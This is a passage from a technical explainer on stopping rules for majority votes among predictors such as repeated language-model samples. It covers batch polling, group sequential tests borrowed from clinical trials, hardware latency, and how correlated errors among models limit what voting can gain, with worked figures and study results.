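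This test calls for some caution because it came from a competitor and used different models and probe spacing from the original. But *ParaTempo* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which also promotes its own method, found a loss too when probing every 500 tokens. With 16 runs of Qwen3.5-35B on the 2026 AIME problems, Parallel-Probe scored 76.7% and the full vote 87.5%. Two groups have now measured losses far larger than those in the original paper, so users should check the setting on their own questions before relying on it.

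A user can also predict whether an answer is correct, rather than predict the vote. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a small network to estimate how likely each provisional answer is to be right. The network takes the language model's internal states from all the runs as input, so it can compare answers with one another. When any answer scores above a threshold, the user returns it and cancels the remaining runs. This method reached the same peak accuracy as verifiers that judge each run alone, in less than half the time. Scoring the answers of 16 runs took 0.006 seconds, while asking a language model to read the solutions and pick one took about 130 seconds, which is too long to repeat at every probe. Unlike the vote-based rules, this method needs training questions with known answers.

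### What parallel runs cost on real hardware

Most of these savings are counts of tokens in stored runs. Zhang and colleagues measured seconds, with all runs sharing a single A100 graphics processor. Their own method, ParaTempo, averages each run's last few probes and treats the run as settled when they concentrate on one answer. It stops settled runs but keeps their votes, cancels undecided ones, and fills the free places with copies of promising runs that continue separately. The vote ends when one answer has enough confidence-weighted support. On the 2026 AIME problems with Qwen3.5-35B, they measured:

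| Method | Accuracy | Seconds | Total tokens | Tokens in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 72.3% | 92 | 12,600 | 12,600 |
| Full vote of 16 | 87.5% | 251 | 229,700 | 15,600 |
| Parallel-Probe | 76.7% | 223 | 164,000 | 12,500 |
| ParaTempo | 83.3% | 198 | 161,900 | 10,200 |

The 16 parallel runs took 2.7 times as long as a single run, mainly because they slowed one another down. Each produced about 62 tokens per second, compared with 137 for a run that had the processor to itself. Waiting for the longest run explains only a small part of the increase, because that run was only about a quarter longer than a single run.

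Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that 16 parallel solutions took barely longer than one. The type of model probably explains some of the difference. Qwen3.5-35B is a mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. Parallel runs tend to use different parts, so the processor has to fetch more parameters at every step, and fewer runs share each fetch.

Waiting for the slowest run also added little time, because the runs took nearly equal time. Zhang and colleagues limited each run to 16,384 tokens, and in the full vote the average run had about 14,400 tokens and the longest 15,600. ParaTempo and Parallel-Probe could save time only by stopping before most runs had finished, and both lost accuracy on these problems.

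The measurements also show that the number of sequential tokens is a poor measure of latency. ParaTempo cut sequential tokens by 35% but time by only 21%, and Parallel-Probe cut them by 20% and time by 11%. Running the probes probably accounts for part of the difference. If the ratio is similar elsewhere, the 31–36% reduction in sequential tokens that Zheng and colleagues report for Parallel-Probe would shorten the wait by closer to 20%.

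Asking fewer predictors at a time reduces the load on the processor, but usually not by enough to make up for the extra waiting. In the same test, voting in groups and stopping early used less than half the tokens of the full vote but took 280 seconds instead of 251. In *From Discovery to Decision*, making 16 calls at once was 2.2 to 3.2 times faster than making them in groups of four and stopping when the result was certain.

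Memory also limits how many runs can proceed at once. All runs on a question start from the same prompt, so the processor can store it once for all of them. This saves little on a competition problem, because the prompt is short and each run has to store thousands of tokens of its own reasoning. Storing this reasoning slowed the machine at 64 solutions in the test by Wang and colleagues. Runs that do not fit in memory have to queue, and each cancelled run makes room for one of them.

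## Polling in batches

Batch voting falls between asking predictors one at a time and starting them all at once. The user starts b predictors together, counts the answers, and either stops or starts b more. Setting b = 1 gives a sequential vote, and b = 11 gives the full parallel vote.

### Batches of three

Suppose the user in the running example asks three predictors at a time and stops when one answer is at least three votes ahead at the end of a batch. Each batch changes the right answer's lead by +3 with probability 0.343, +1 with probability 0.441, −1 with probability 0.189 and −3 with probability 0.027.

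Polling continues while the lead is between −2 and 2. What happens next depends only on the current lead, so the poll is a Markov chain with five states. Let T(i) be the expected number of further rounds from a lead of i:

- T(2) = 1 + 0.189 · T(1) + 0.027 · T(−1)
- T(1) = 1 + 0.441 · T(2) + 0.189 · T(0) + 0.027 · T(−2)
- T(0) = 1 + 0.441 · T(1) + 0.189 · T(−1)
- T(−1) = 1 + 0.343 · T(2) + 0.441 · T(0) + 0.189 · T(−2)
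- T(−2) = 1 + 0.343 · T(1) + 0.441 · T(−1)

The chance P(i) that the right answer wins satisfies similar equations, with the probability of winning in the next batch in place of the 1. For example, P(0) = 0.343 + 0.441 · P(1) + 0.189 · P(−1). The solutions are:

| Right answer's lead | Further rounds | Chance that the right answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.51 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.979 |
| 0 | 2.61 | 0.944 |
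| −1 | 3.28 | 0.895 |
| −2 | 3.22 | 0.731 |

Starting from a lead of 0, a poll takes an average of 2.61 rounds and 7.83 votes and is right 94.4% of the time. Polling one vote at a time with the same margin takes an average of 6.41 votes and is right 92.7% of the time.

Batching raises accuracy because the lead can overshoot the margin of three. A single vote changes the lead by one, so a sequential poll always ends at a lead of exactly three. With batches, 64% of polls end at a lead of three, where the winning answer is right 92.7% of the time. Another 23% end at four, with 96.7% accuracy, and 13% end at five, with 98.6%. Overall accuracy is 94.4%.

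The extra votes have the same cause. If the right answer leads by two and the next vote is also right, a sequential poll stops. A batch also includes the two votes after that, and there is a 9% chance that both are wrong, which reduces the lead to one and requires another round.

Comparing the two rules' vote counts directly understates the value of batches, because the batch rule is more accurate. Polling one vote at a time would also reach 94.4% accuracy if it required a lead of four on a random 42% of questions and a lead of three on the rest. That takes 7.64 votes on average, so at equal accuracy the batches use only 0.19 more votes and take five fewer rounds. Waves that contain just enough votes to reach the margin, as in iterative redundancy, would also need 7.64 votes, in 2.84 rounds.

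These comparisons assume that every round takes the same amount of time. If run times are exponential with a mean of 1, a batch of three takes 1.83 units of time on average, because the user waits for the slowest predictor, and the whole poll takes 4.79. Keeping three predictors running and replacing each one as it finishes would reach a lead of three in 2.14 units. Batches work well when predictors finish at about the same time or when starting a round adds overhead.

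### Putting a price on waiting

How large the batches should be depends on what a round costs. In *Asymptotically optimal multistage tests of simple hypotheses*, Bartroff (2007) adds up three losses, which for a vote are

(loss from a wrong answer) · P(error) + (price of a vote) · E(votes) + (price of a round) · E(rounds).

*Optimal Group-Sequential Tests with Groups of Random Size* (2021) covers the two extremes with a single cost function c(m) for a group of m observations. The total cost is the number of observations if c(m) = m, and the number of groups if c(m) = 1.

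Let a vote cost 1 and a wrong answer 100, as in the earlier choice of a margin. For batches of constant size, the best combinations of batch size and lead are then:

| Price of a round | Batch size | Lead required | Rounds | Votes | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9.35 | 9.35 | 0.967 | 12.6 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 4.67 | 9.35 | 0.967 | 13.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 2.64 | 10.57 | 0.973 | 14.6 |
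| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1.84 | 9.19 | 0.955 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 1.39 | 9.70 | 0.950 | 20.2 |
| 15 | 10 | 2 | 1.11 | 11.15 | 0.947 | 33.1 |
| 30 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 0.922 | 48.8 |

Polling one vote at a time is best only if delay doesn't matter, and even then batches of two do equally well. A lead of four can arise only after an even number of votes, so checking after every second vote halves the number of rounds without adding votes. As delay matters more, the best batch size grows and the lead required to stop shrinks. With batches of ten, the user stops after the first round unless the vote is tied. Once the delay of a round outweighs the compute for about 21 votes, planning for a tie-break round is no longer worthwhile, and the best choice is a single round of 11.

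Batches of three are not the best choice at any of these per-round penalties, but a batch size close to the best one does nearly as well. With a penalty of 0.5 per round, the total for batches of three is only 0.2 higher than for batches of four.

### Choosing each batch from the count so far

A constant batch size ignores what the user has learned. After a 4–3 result it may be worth asking many more predictors, and after 5–2 none. Backward induction finds the best plan by starting with the last decision. Suppose that a round costs as much as one vote, a wrong answer costs 100, and the user has time for at most two rounds. Before the last round, the user's best choice depends only on the lead:

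| Lead | Loss if the user stops | Best final batch | Loss with that batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 11 | 19.8 |
| 1 | 30.0 | 10 | 18.8 |
| 2 | 15.5 | 7 | 15.9 |

The last column includes the votes, the round and the remaining risk of error. It is best to continue at a lead of 0 or 1 and to stop at a lead of 2. At a lead of 3, stopping gives a loss of 7.3, and no batch gives a lower one.

Now consider the first round. A batch of seven splits 4–3 with probability 0.324, which leads to a second round and a loss of 18.8. Otherwise the user stops at a lead of three, five or seven. The total is

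1 + 7 + 0.324 · 18.8 + 0.343 · 7.3 + 0.251 · 1.4 + 0.083 · 0.3 = 17.0.

First batches of five and nine give 17.4 and 17.1, and the other sizes are no better than seven. The best plan is therefore to poll seven predictors, then ten more only if the first seven split 4–3. A single round of 11 is worse, at 19.8.

Each repetition of the calculation allows one more round. The cost falls to 16.1 with three rounds and to 15.4 with no limit. The unlimited plan polls six predictors at first and six more after any tie, polls two more whenever one answer leads by two, and stops at a lead of four. Two rounds provide 64% of the possible improvement over a single round, and three provide 85%. Varying the batch size makes little difference here, since the cost with constant batches of five is 15.5.

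Statisticians call such plans sequentially planned tests, a term from work by Norbert Schmitz in 1993. Novikov (2022), in *Group sequential hypothesis tests with variable group sizes*, computes them with the same recursion. Let z be the likelihood ratio so far and ρᵢ(z) the lowest achievable loss with i rounds left. Then ρᵢ(z) is the smaller of the loss from stopping and

the minimum over m of [price of a group of m + expected value of ρᵢ₋₁ after m more observations].

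His main example is a vote among very weak predictors. It tests whether the probability of a "yes" is 0.52 or 0.48, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. Each vote costs 10 and each round costs 1,000, the same as 100 votes.

| Plan | Groups | Observations | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed sample | 1 | 1,691 | 17,910 |
| Best plan in an earlier comparison | 9.3 | 892 | 18,254 |
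| Novikov's plan | 2.07 | 944 | 11,510 |

The earlier plan used fewer observations than Novikov's, but it split them into so many groups that its total cost was higher than that of a single fixed sample. Polling one vote at a time would require a lead of 37 here and take about 834 votes on average. Novikov's plan uses only 13% more votes but needs about two rounds instead of 834.

Bartroff measured the benefit of varying the batch size at a much more demanding target. His test of whether a probability is 0.4 or 0.6 is equivalent to a vote among predictors with an accuracy of 0.6 that stops at a lead of about 25. If each round adds overhead equal to five votes, the best constant batch size is 43, which takes 154 votes and 3.6 rounds. His variable plan takes 5.9 rounds but only 125 votes, as few as polling one predictor at a time. Counting each round as five votes, its total is about 10% lower.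 The advantage falls to about 7% when the overhead of a round equals 25 votes, because a good plan then has few rounds in which to adjust the batch size.

The variable plan starts with a large batch that is still too small to reach the threshold on average, so the lead rarely overshoots by much. Here the first batch has 59 votes and brings the lead about halfway to the threshold on average. The plan then sizes each later batch by the remaining distance. When the threshold is very far away, one batch reduces a remaining distance of x to roughly √(x log x), so the batches shrink quickly. Bartroff proves that any efficient plan must follow this schedule in the limit where the penalties per vote and per round approach zero. Constant batches either overshoot the threshold by a lot or take many rounds to reach it.

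### How few rounds are enough

In 1983, Gary Lorden asked how many rounds a test needs to match the average sample size of a fully sequential one. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain his answer in *Beyond boundaries*. Two rounds are enough if the sequential test has the same average sample size under both hypotheses, and otherwise the test needs three. Two rounds are therefore enough for a yes-or-no vote with equal accuracy and equal error limits on both sides.

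The two-round test works as follows. Let t be the average number of votes that the SPRT would take.

1. Ask slightly more than t predictors, where the surplus is large compared with √t but small compared with t.
2. Stop if the lead has reached the SPRT's threshold.
3. Otherwise, ask enough further predictors to complete a fixed vote that meets the error target alone.

After t votes the average lead is about at the threshold, and individual leads vary around that average by an amount of order √t. The surplus is therefore enough to take nearly every poll past the threshold. The second round may be several times as large as the first, but it happens so rarely that it adds almost nothing to the average number of votes. Without it, the user would have to decide the unclear polls on too little evidence.

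The result holds as the permitted error approaches zero, but convergence is slow. For a target of one error in 20 million with p = 0.7, sequential voting stops at a lead of 20, which takes 50 votes on average, while a fixed vote needs 163. Polling a first batch of 70, then continuing to 165 if neither answer leads by 20, also meets the target. It takes about 82 votes and 1.12 rounds on average, since only one question in eight needs a second round. This achieves roughly 70% of the sequential rule's reduction in votes relative to the fixed vote.

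In *3-stage and 4-stage tests with deterministic stage sizes and non-iid data*, Xing and Fellouris (2022) fix all the batch sizes in advance, which is easier to organise than choosing each size from the count so far. In their numerical study of normally distributed data, the four-stage test used at most 50% more observations than the SPRT when one of the two hypotheses was true, and clearly fewer than the three-stage test.

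Their tests also have an advantage when neither hypothesis is true. If the predictors are only guessing on some question, so that p is 0.5 instead of 0.7, waiting for a lead of 20 takes 400 votes on average, whereas the two-round plan above never takes more than 165. In all three of Xing and Fellouris's test problems, the SPRT likewise needs far more observations than the multistage tests when the truth is halfway between the hypotheses. For a user who is unsure of the predictors' accuracy, a small number of preset batches can therefore be safer than an unlimited sequential vote, as well as quicker.

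### Interim looks in clinical trials

Medical trials have used batches for decades, because checking the results after every patient is rarely practical. In a group sequential design, researchers examine the data after each group of patients and stop early if one treatment is clearly better. They usually want to limit the chance of concluding that one treatment is better when both are equally good. The corresponding error in a vote with unknown shares is declaring a mode when two answers are equally common.

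Five looks at the ordinary 5% level produce a false winner about 14% of the time, so the designer has to divide the permitted 5% among them. Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 that every look should use the same stricter level, which is 1.6% for five looks. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 that the first looks should be extremely strict, which leaves a level of 4.1% for the last. For a vote of up to 100 with a look after every 20 votes, the usual normal approximation gives these stopping scores:

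| Votes so far | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16–4 | never |
| 40 | 28–12 | 31–9 |
| 60 | 40–20 | 41–19 |
| 80 | 51–29 | 51–29 |
| 100 | 63–37 | 61–39 |

A single test after 100 votes would require a 60–40 split. The O'Brien–Fleming design requires a lead of 22 votes at every look, so it is the margin rule with a cap, checked at the end of each batch. Pocock's design requires a lead that grows with the square root of the number of votes, so it ends clear-cut polls sooner but requires a larger lead at the last look.

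Both designs assume a preset number of equally spaced looks. Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed both conditions with a spending function, which limits how much of the 5% researchers may have used once a given share of the data is in. Researchers can then look when it is convenient, as long as the total used stays within that limit. An anytime-valid rule is more flexible because it needs no planned final size, but it requires stronger evidence at any given look.

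Novikov also applied his method to early trials of cancer treatments, with at most three groups of patients. One trial tests whether tumours regress in 20% of patients or only 5%. His plan needs 23.3 patients on average if the treatment works, compared with 26.8 under Fleming's standard plan. It needs more patients than Fleming's if the treatment does not work (34.1 compared with 31.6), because he gave the first case 99% of the weight when minimising the average.

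### Batches in language-model voting

Early-Stopping Self-Consistency (ESC) is a batch rule, since it stops when a whole window of answers agrees. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) describes each window as a set of answers sampled in parallel. Yiwei Li and colleagues argue in *Escape Sky-high Cost* (2024) that windows also help accuracy, because checking after every sample makes the rule more likely to stop too early. In the running example, batches of three are likewise more accurate than single votes with the same margin. But a user who checks after every vote can compensate by requiring a larger lead, so the accuracy gain is more a reason for a stricter threshold than for batches.

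Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning*, measured the effect of batches on time and compute. Their method, ReASC, accepts the model's first answer if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise it samples more answers and applies the Beta rule, with extra weight for confident ones. They ran it on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model:

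| Method | Answers per batch | Accuracy | Compute (trillion operations) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta rule | 1 | 89.39% | 7.57 | 17,420 |
| ESC | 4 | 89.39% | 8.03 | 8,326 |
| ReASC | 1 | 89.54% | 6.43 | 14,125 |
| ReASC | 4 | 89.54% | 7.75 | 5,509 |

Sampling four answers at a time made ReASC 2.6 times as fast, used 21% more compute and left its accuracy unchanged. The batched version still used less than half the compute of a full vote of 16, which took 18.70 trillion operations and scored 89.46%. The timing comparison does not include the full vote, which may well be faster on hardware that can run all 16 answers together.

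## When predictors make the same mistakes

The running example assumes that every predictor is right 70% of the time on every question. Real predictors do better on some questions than on others, and this alone makes them share errors. Suppose a user samples one language model many times on each question in a set. The samples are independent draws, so on a given question, one wrong answer doesn't make another more likely. Across the whole set, though, a sample is more likely to be wrong if another sample got the same question wrong, because that question is probably hard for the model.

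### An average accuracy that misleads

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, of which 80% are easy (p = 0.9) and 20% are hard (p = 0.4). A single vote is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80% of the time. A user who assumes 80% accuracy on every question and stops voting once one answer leads by three votes expects to be right 98.5% of the time. The actual accuracy is 84.5%, because this rule gets 99.9% of the easy questions right but only 22.9% of the hard ones.

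The user can't detect the problem from the average number of votes, which is 4.6 per question when they expect 4.8. Easy questions need 3.7 votes on average and hard ones need 8.1, so hard questions take 35% of the votes although they are only a fifth of the total. More votes make a wrong answer more likely on hard questions: a single vote is right 40% of the time, but stopping at a lead of five gives the right answer only 11.6% of the time.

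If accuracy were constant, every poll that ended at a lead of three would be equally reliable. Here the long polls are much less reliable than the short ones:

| Final score | Share of polls | Chance that the winning answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 64.0% | 93.1% |
| 4–1 | 19.8% | 84.2% |
| 5–2 | 7.2% | 68.6% |
| 6–3 | 3.2% | 50.2% |
| 7–4 | 1.8% | 36.0% |

A long poll suggests that the question is hard, and the leading answer to a hard question is usually wrong. After a 7–4 vote, a user who knew the mix of easy and hard questions would be right more often by returning the answer with four votes.

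With unlimited votes, the majority is right on every easy question and wrong on every hard one. Accuracy therefore tends to 80%, the share of easy questions, which in this example is no better than a single vote. It is higher in between:

| Fixed vote | Accuracy | Lead required | Accuracy | Votes on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 1 | 80.0% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 84.8% | 2 | 85.2% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 85.7% | 3 | 84.5% | 4.6 |
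| 11 | 84.9% | 4 | 83.3% | 6.7 |
| 101 | 80.4% | 5 | 82.3% | 8.8 |

Stopping at a lead of two is more accurate than taking the full vote of 11 and uses a quarter of the votes. A parallel vote of five is slightly more accurate still and takes a single round. Sequential polling normally makes up for its delay by using extra votes on close questions, but here extra votes often reduce accuracy on those questions.

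Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gets the whole accuracy curve by averaging the earlier formula for the gain from two more votes over all questions. In the example, going from 2m + 1 votes to 2m + 3 changes the accuracy by

C(2m + 1, m) · [0.64 · 0.09ᵐ⁺¹ − 0.04 · 0.24ᵐ⁺¹].

The gain on easy questions starts larger than the loss on hard ones but shrinks faster, because accuracy on easy questions is further from one half. Going from one vote to three raises overall accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, three to five raises it by 0.9, and five to seven lowers it by 0.1.

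Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, observed such a rise and fall when they took votes from GPT-3.5 on physics questions. If a share α of questions has accuracy p₁ and the rest have accuracy p₂, below one half, they put the best number of votes at about

2 · ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))].

This applies when accuracy rises before it falls. It gives 5.7 for the mixture above, where the best odd number is five.

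*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports a real case with almost the same proportions. Six language models judged whether coding agents had met particular requirements, and each model judged every requirement nine times. GPT-OSS-120B was right more often than not on 80.2% of the requirements. On the other 19.8%, a single judgment was right 10.5% of the time, and a vote of seven was right 2.4% of the time. Compared with a single judgment, the model's overall score was 0.6 points higher with three votes but 3.6 points lower with nine. The other five models gained from nine votes. Splitting the requirements this way somewhat exaggerates the effect of voting, because the same nine judgments determined both which group a requirement fell into and the accuracy measured for that group.

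### Three measures of shared error

The usual measure is the correlation ρ between two votes' errors. It is zero if the errors are unrelated and one if both votes are always right or wrong together. For repeated samples of one model, Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, derives it from the way accuracy varies between questions:

ρ = Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄)),

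where p̄ is the average accuracy. In the worked mixture the variance is 0.04, so ρ = 0.04/0.16 = 0.25.

A user can estimate the correlation ρ by calling the model twice on each question in a set with known answers. If the average accuracy p̄ is above one half, three votes are certain to be more accurate than one when ρ is below 1 − 1/(2p̄). At an average accuracy of 80%, this threshold is 0.375. Above the threshold, extra votes may use more compute without improving accuracy, whether the user collects them in parallel or in sequence.

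Correlation is much less useful for predicting the accuracy of large votes than of small ones. At an average accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.25, Liu's bounds put the accuracy of three votes between 82.4% and 88.4%, but the accuracy of unlimited votes between 69% and 100%. To predict the benefit of a large vote, the user also has to know how accuracy is distributed across the questions.

A common assumption is the beta-binomial model, in which each question's accuracy comes from a Beta distribution and the votes are independent given that accuracy. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) writes the distribution's two parameters as

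a = p̄(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p̄)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

The accuracy of three votes is then p̄ + p̄(1 − p̄)(2p̄ − 1)(1 − ρ)²/(1 + ρ). The table compares this model with the worked mixture, which has the same average accuracy and correlation, and with independent errors:

| Votes | Independent errors | Beta-binomial | Worked mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.3% | 84.8% |
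| 5 | 94.2% | 86.0% | 85.7% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 87.8% | 84.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 89.8% | 80.0% |

Under the beta-binomial model, extra votes always help a little, because more questions have an accuracy just above one half than just below. The lead required to stop a sequential vote should still grow with the number of votes, because an answer that leads 3–0 is right 93.5% of the time and one that leads 6–3 only 73.4%. If a poll runs long, it is often better to stop and ask a different kind of predictor. Certifying that an answer is the predictors' most common one doesn't show that it is right, because on a hard question the most common answer is wrong.

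The effective number of votes converts the correlation into a count. According to *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the share of right answers among N correlated votes has variance p̄(1 − p̄)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. For n independent votes, the variance is p̄(1 − p̄)/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

At a correlation of ρ = 0.25, five votes count as 2.5 independent votes and 11 votes count as 3.1. No number of votes can count as more than 1/ρ = 4. A small parallel vote therefore collects most of the available evidence in one round, and sequential polling can save little by comparison.

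The effective number of votes describes how much the share of right votes fluctuates, and it can overstate the accuracy of the majority. The majority of three independent votes would be right 89.6% of the time here, but the majority of the 11 correlated votes, whose effective number is 3.1, is right only 84.9% of the time.

### How often language models share errors

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often samples from one model repeat the same mistake. In a graduate course, 53 participants collected 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 for each question they tested. On GPQA, at least 80% of the largest model's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. For 28% of the questions, every participant who tested the question got samples that strongly favoured a wrong answer, even though participants wrote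 their own prompts.

Part of this agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, the largest model's majority answer stayed the same on only 56% of the questions tested. In a simulation on the stored samples, stopping once a consensus appeared reduced the average number of samples from 50 to 19.8. The error rate was 60.3% with either method, and neither could correct the repeated mistakes.

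Different models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random errors would match a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

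In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. On 1,000 items from the dataset MNLI, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes counted as only 2.2 independent votes. The first five models provided 2.0. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent voters with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. On a second dataset, the panel scored 77.7% and the best model 84.2%.

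Some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings, because people disagree on many of these items. Kohli grouped the MNLI items by how much people disagreed and found that disagreement explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with finer groups, so the models mostly share mistakes for other reasons.

Unanimous answers were also less reliable than they would have been with independent voters. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas nine independent voters would have been right on over 99.9%. A sequential vote that stops after a few matching answers has the same problem.

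Correlations were similar or higher on other tasks. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models with a correlation of 0.52 were equivalent to 1.6 independent votes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies on 568 questions. The correlation among people is typically 0.1 to 0.3. In *Unanimously Bullish*, three models predicting share prices had a correlation of 0.96. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if they had voted independently.

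When predictors make the same mistakes, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best single predictor. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) polled 15 models and found that their majority vote was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

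No vote can return the right answer if every predictor is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 problems from MATH-500. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, which limits the accuracy of any vote among them to 94.8%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted that all would be wrong on only 2.3%. The exact rate is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, and a few errors in the answer key would change it a lot. The result still suggests that pairwise correlations understate how often a large group fails together.

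Some frontier models share fewer mistakes. In the study of coding and research judgments, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 had similar scores, but their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. GPT-5.4 was too strict about optional coding requirements, while the other two sometimes failed to notice skipped steps.

### Votes produced in different ways

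An additional vote improves accuracy more if its errors have a different cause from those of the earlier votes. In the worked mixture, two samples of the model disagree on 24% of questions. A third sample is right on only 70% of those, because disagreement is more common on hard questions. Replacing the third sample with an unrelated predictor that is right on 80% of them raises overall accuracy from 84.8% to 87.2%, higher than any vote in the table for this mixture.

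Agreement is also stronger evidence that an answer is right when the predictors' errors are unrelated. Two matching samples in the mixture are right 89.5% of the time, while matching answers from two predictors that are each 80% accurate and have unrelated errors are right 94.1% of the time.

Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, apply this to mathematics by asking one model for two kinds of solution. One is ordinary written reasoning, known as chain of thought (CoT). The other is a short computer program that calculates the answer, known as program of thought (PoT). Written solutions often contain arithmetic slips, whereas programs calculate correctly but may contain the wrong formula. The fastest version of CoT-PoT works as follows:

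1. Generate one written solution and one program, each using the model's most probable output, and run the program.
2. If the two answers match, stop and return that answer.
3. Otherwise keep alternating between written solutions and programs, now with random sampling, until any written answer matches any program's answer.
4. Also stop if the Beta rule finds a clear leader among all the answers, or after 40 samples.

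The test used five models on 500 questions from each of five mathematics and data-reasoning benchmarks:

| Method | Accuracy | Samples on average |
|---|---|---|
| Full vote, written solutions only | 84.6% | 40 |
| Beta rule, written solutions only | 84.6% | 7.2 |
| CoT-PoT, stop at any match | 85.4% | 4.3 |
| CoT-PoT, only the first pair may match | 85.6% | 6.3 |
| Best full vote with both kinds of solution | 85.7% | 40 |

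CoT-PoT stopped after two samples on 78.6% of questions. Since it always needs the first written solution and program, a user can generate both at once and answer most questions in one round. Variety alone doesn't explain the saving, because the Beta rule needed 8.2 samples with the same alternating solutions but no matching rule. Stopping when the first two written solutions matched was less accurate than CoT-PoT.

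The main overhead is running the programs, which took 0.42 seconds each, or about 0.9 seconds per question. Total token use fell from 81,700 to 8,300 per question. The method requires questions that a program can answer and a model that writes good programs. On the MATH benchmark, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was right 35.6% of the time with written reasoning but only 19.2% with programs. Fine-tuning raised its program accuracy to 32.4%, but stopping at any match then scored 49.8%, below the 51.4% of a full vote on written solutions. A more cautious rule, with a threshold learned from data, scored 51.6% but used 11.8 samples, compared with 8.4 when stopping at any match.

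The written solution and the program can also misread the question in the same way. For example, both treated a yearly salary increase as a single increase. Saparkhan and colleagues estimate that a match is "safe" at least 99% of the time, but they count an answer as safe if it is right or if the full vote would be wrong too. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about misreadings that affect every sample.

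Simpler ways of varying the votes have smaller or less reliable benefits. Sampling more randomly requires no extra compute per call but makes each answer less accurate. When Liu raised a Llama model's sampling temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 on a duplicate-question detection task, the gain from five votes rose from −0.06 to 2.57 points, but single-call accuracy fell. Discarding malformed answers, as MAKER does, can also remove some shared errors.

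Rewording the prompt for each call can raise the cost without reliably improving accuracy. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested this on legal documents. For one model, three calls with different prompts cost 2.02 cents per decision, compared with 0.86 cents for three identical calls. On 30 test items, voting across varied prompts raised the accuracy of four models by 0.2 to 1.1 points over a single varied call. On another 93 items, it lowered accuracy for some of them.

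Choosing models from different families helps less than their lower correlation suggests. If two predictors have error rates e₁ and e₂, the probability that both are wrong is

e₁e₂ + ρ · √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

If two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, both are wrong on 8.0% of questions. Replacing one of them with a less related model might lower the correlation to 0.15. But if the new model is wrong on 25% of questions, both are still wrong on 7.6%.

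Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this with 15 open models, using small classifiers that read each model's internal states to judge whether a claim was true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A user choosing a second model should therefore use questions with known answers to compare how often each candidate is wrong on the same questions as the first model.

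### Weights that allow for correlation

If some predictors are closely related, the user can give each of them less weight. Suppose that five predictors are each right 70% of the time, but three of them are copies that always give the same answer. In a plain majority vote, the copies always form the majority, so the vote is right only 70% of the time. Giving each copy a third of a vote leaves three independent votes and raises accuracy to 78.4%. In a sequential vote, the user can run one copy and skip the other two, which also saves compute.

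Weights do not help if all the predictors are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated, because there is no reason to favour one over another. Setting weights also requires data with known answers, which are needed to estimate the correlations between the predictors' errors. With 11 predictors, there are 55 pairwise correlations to estimate.

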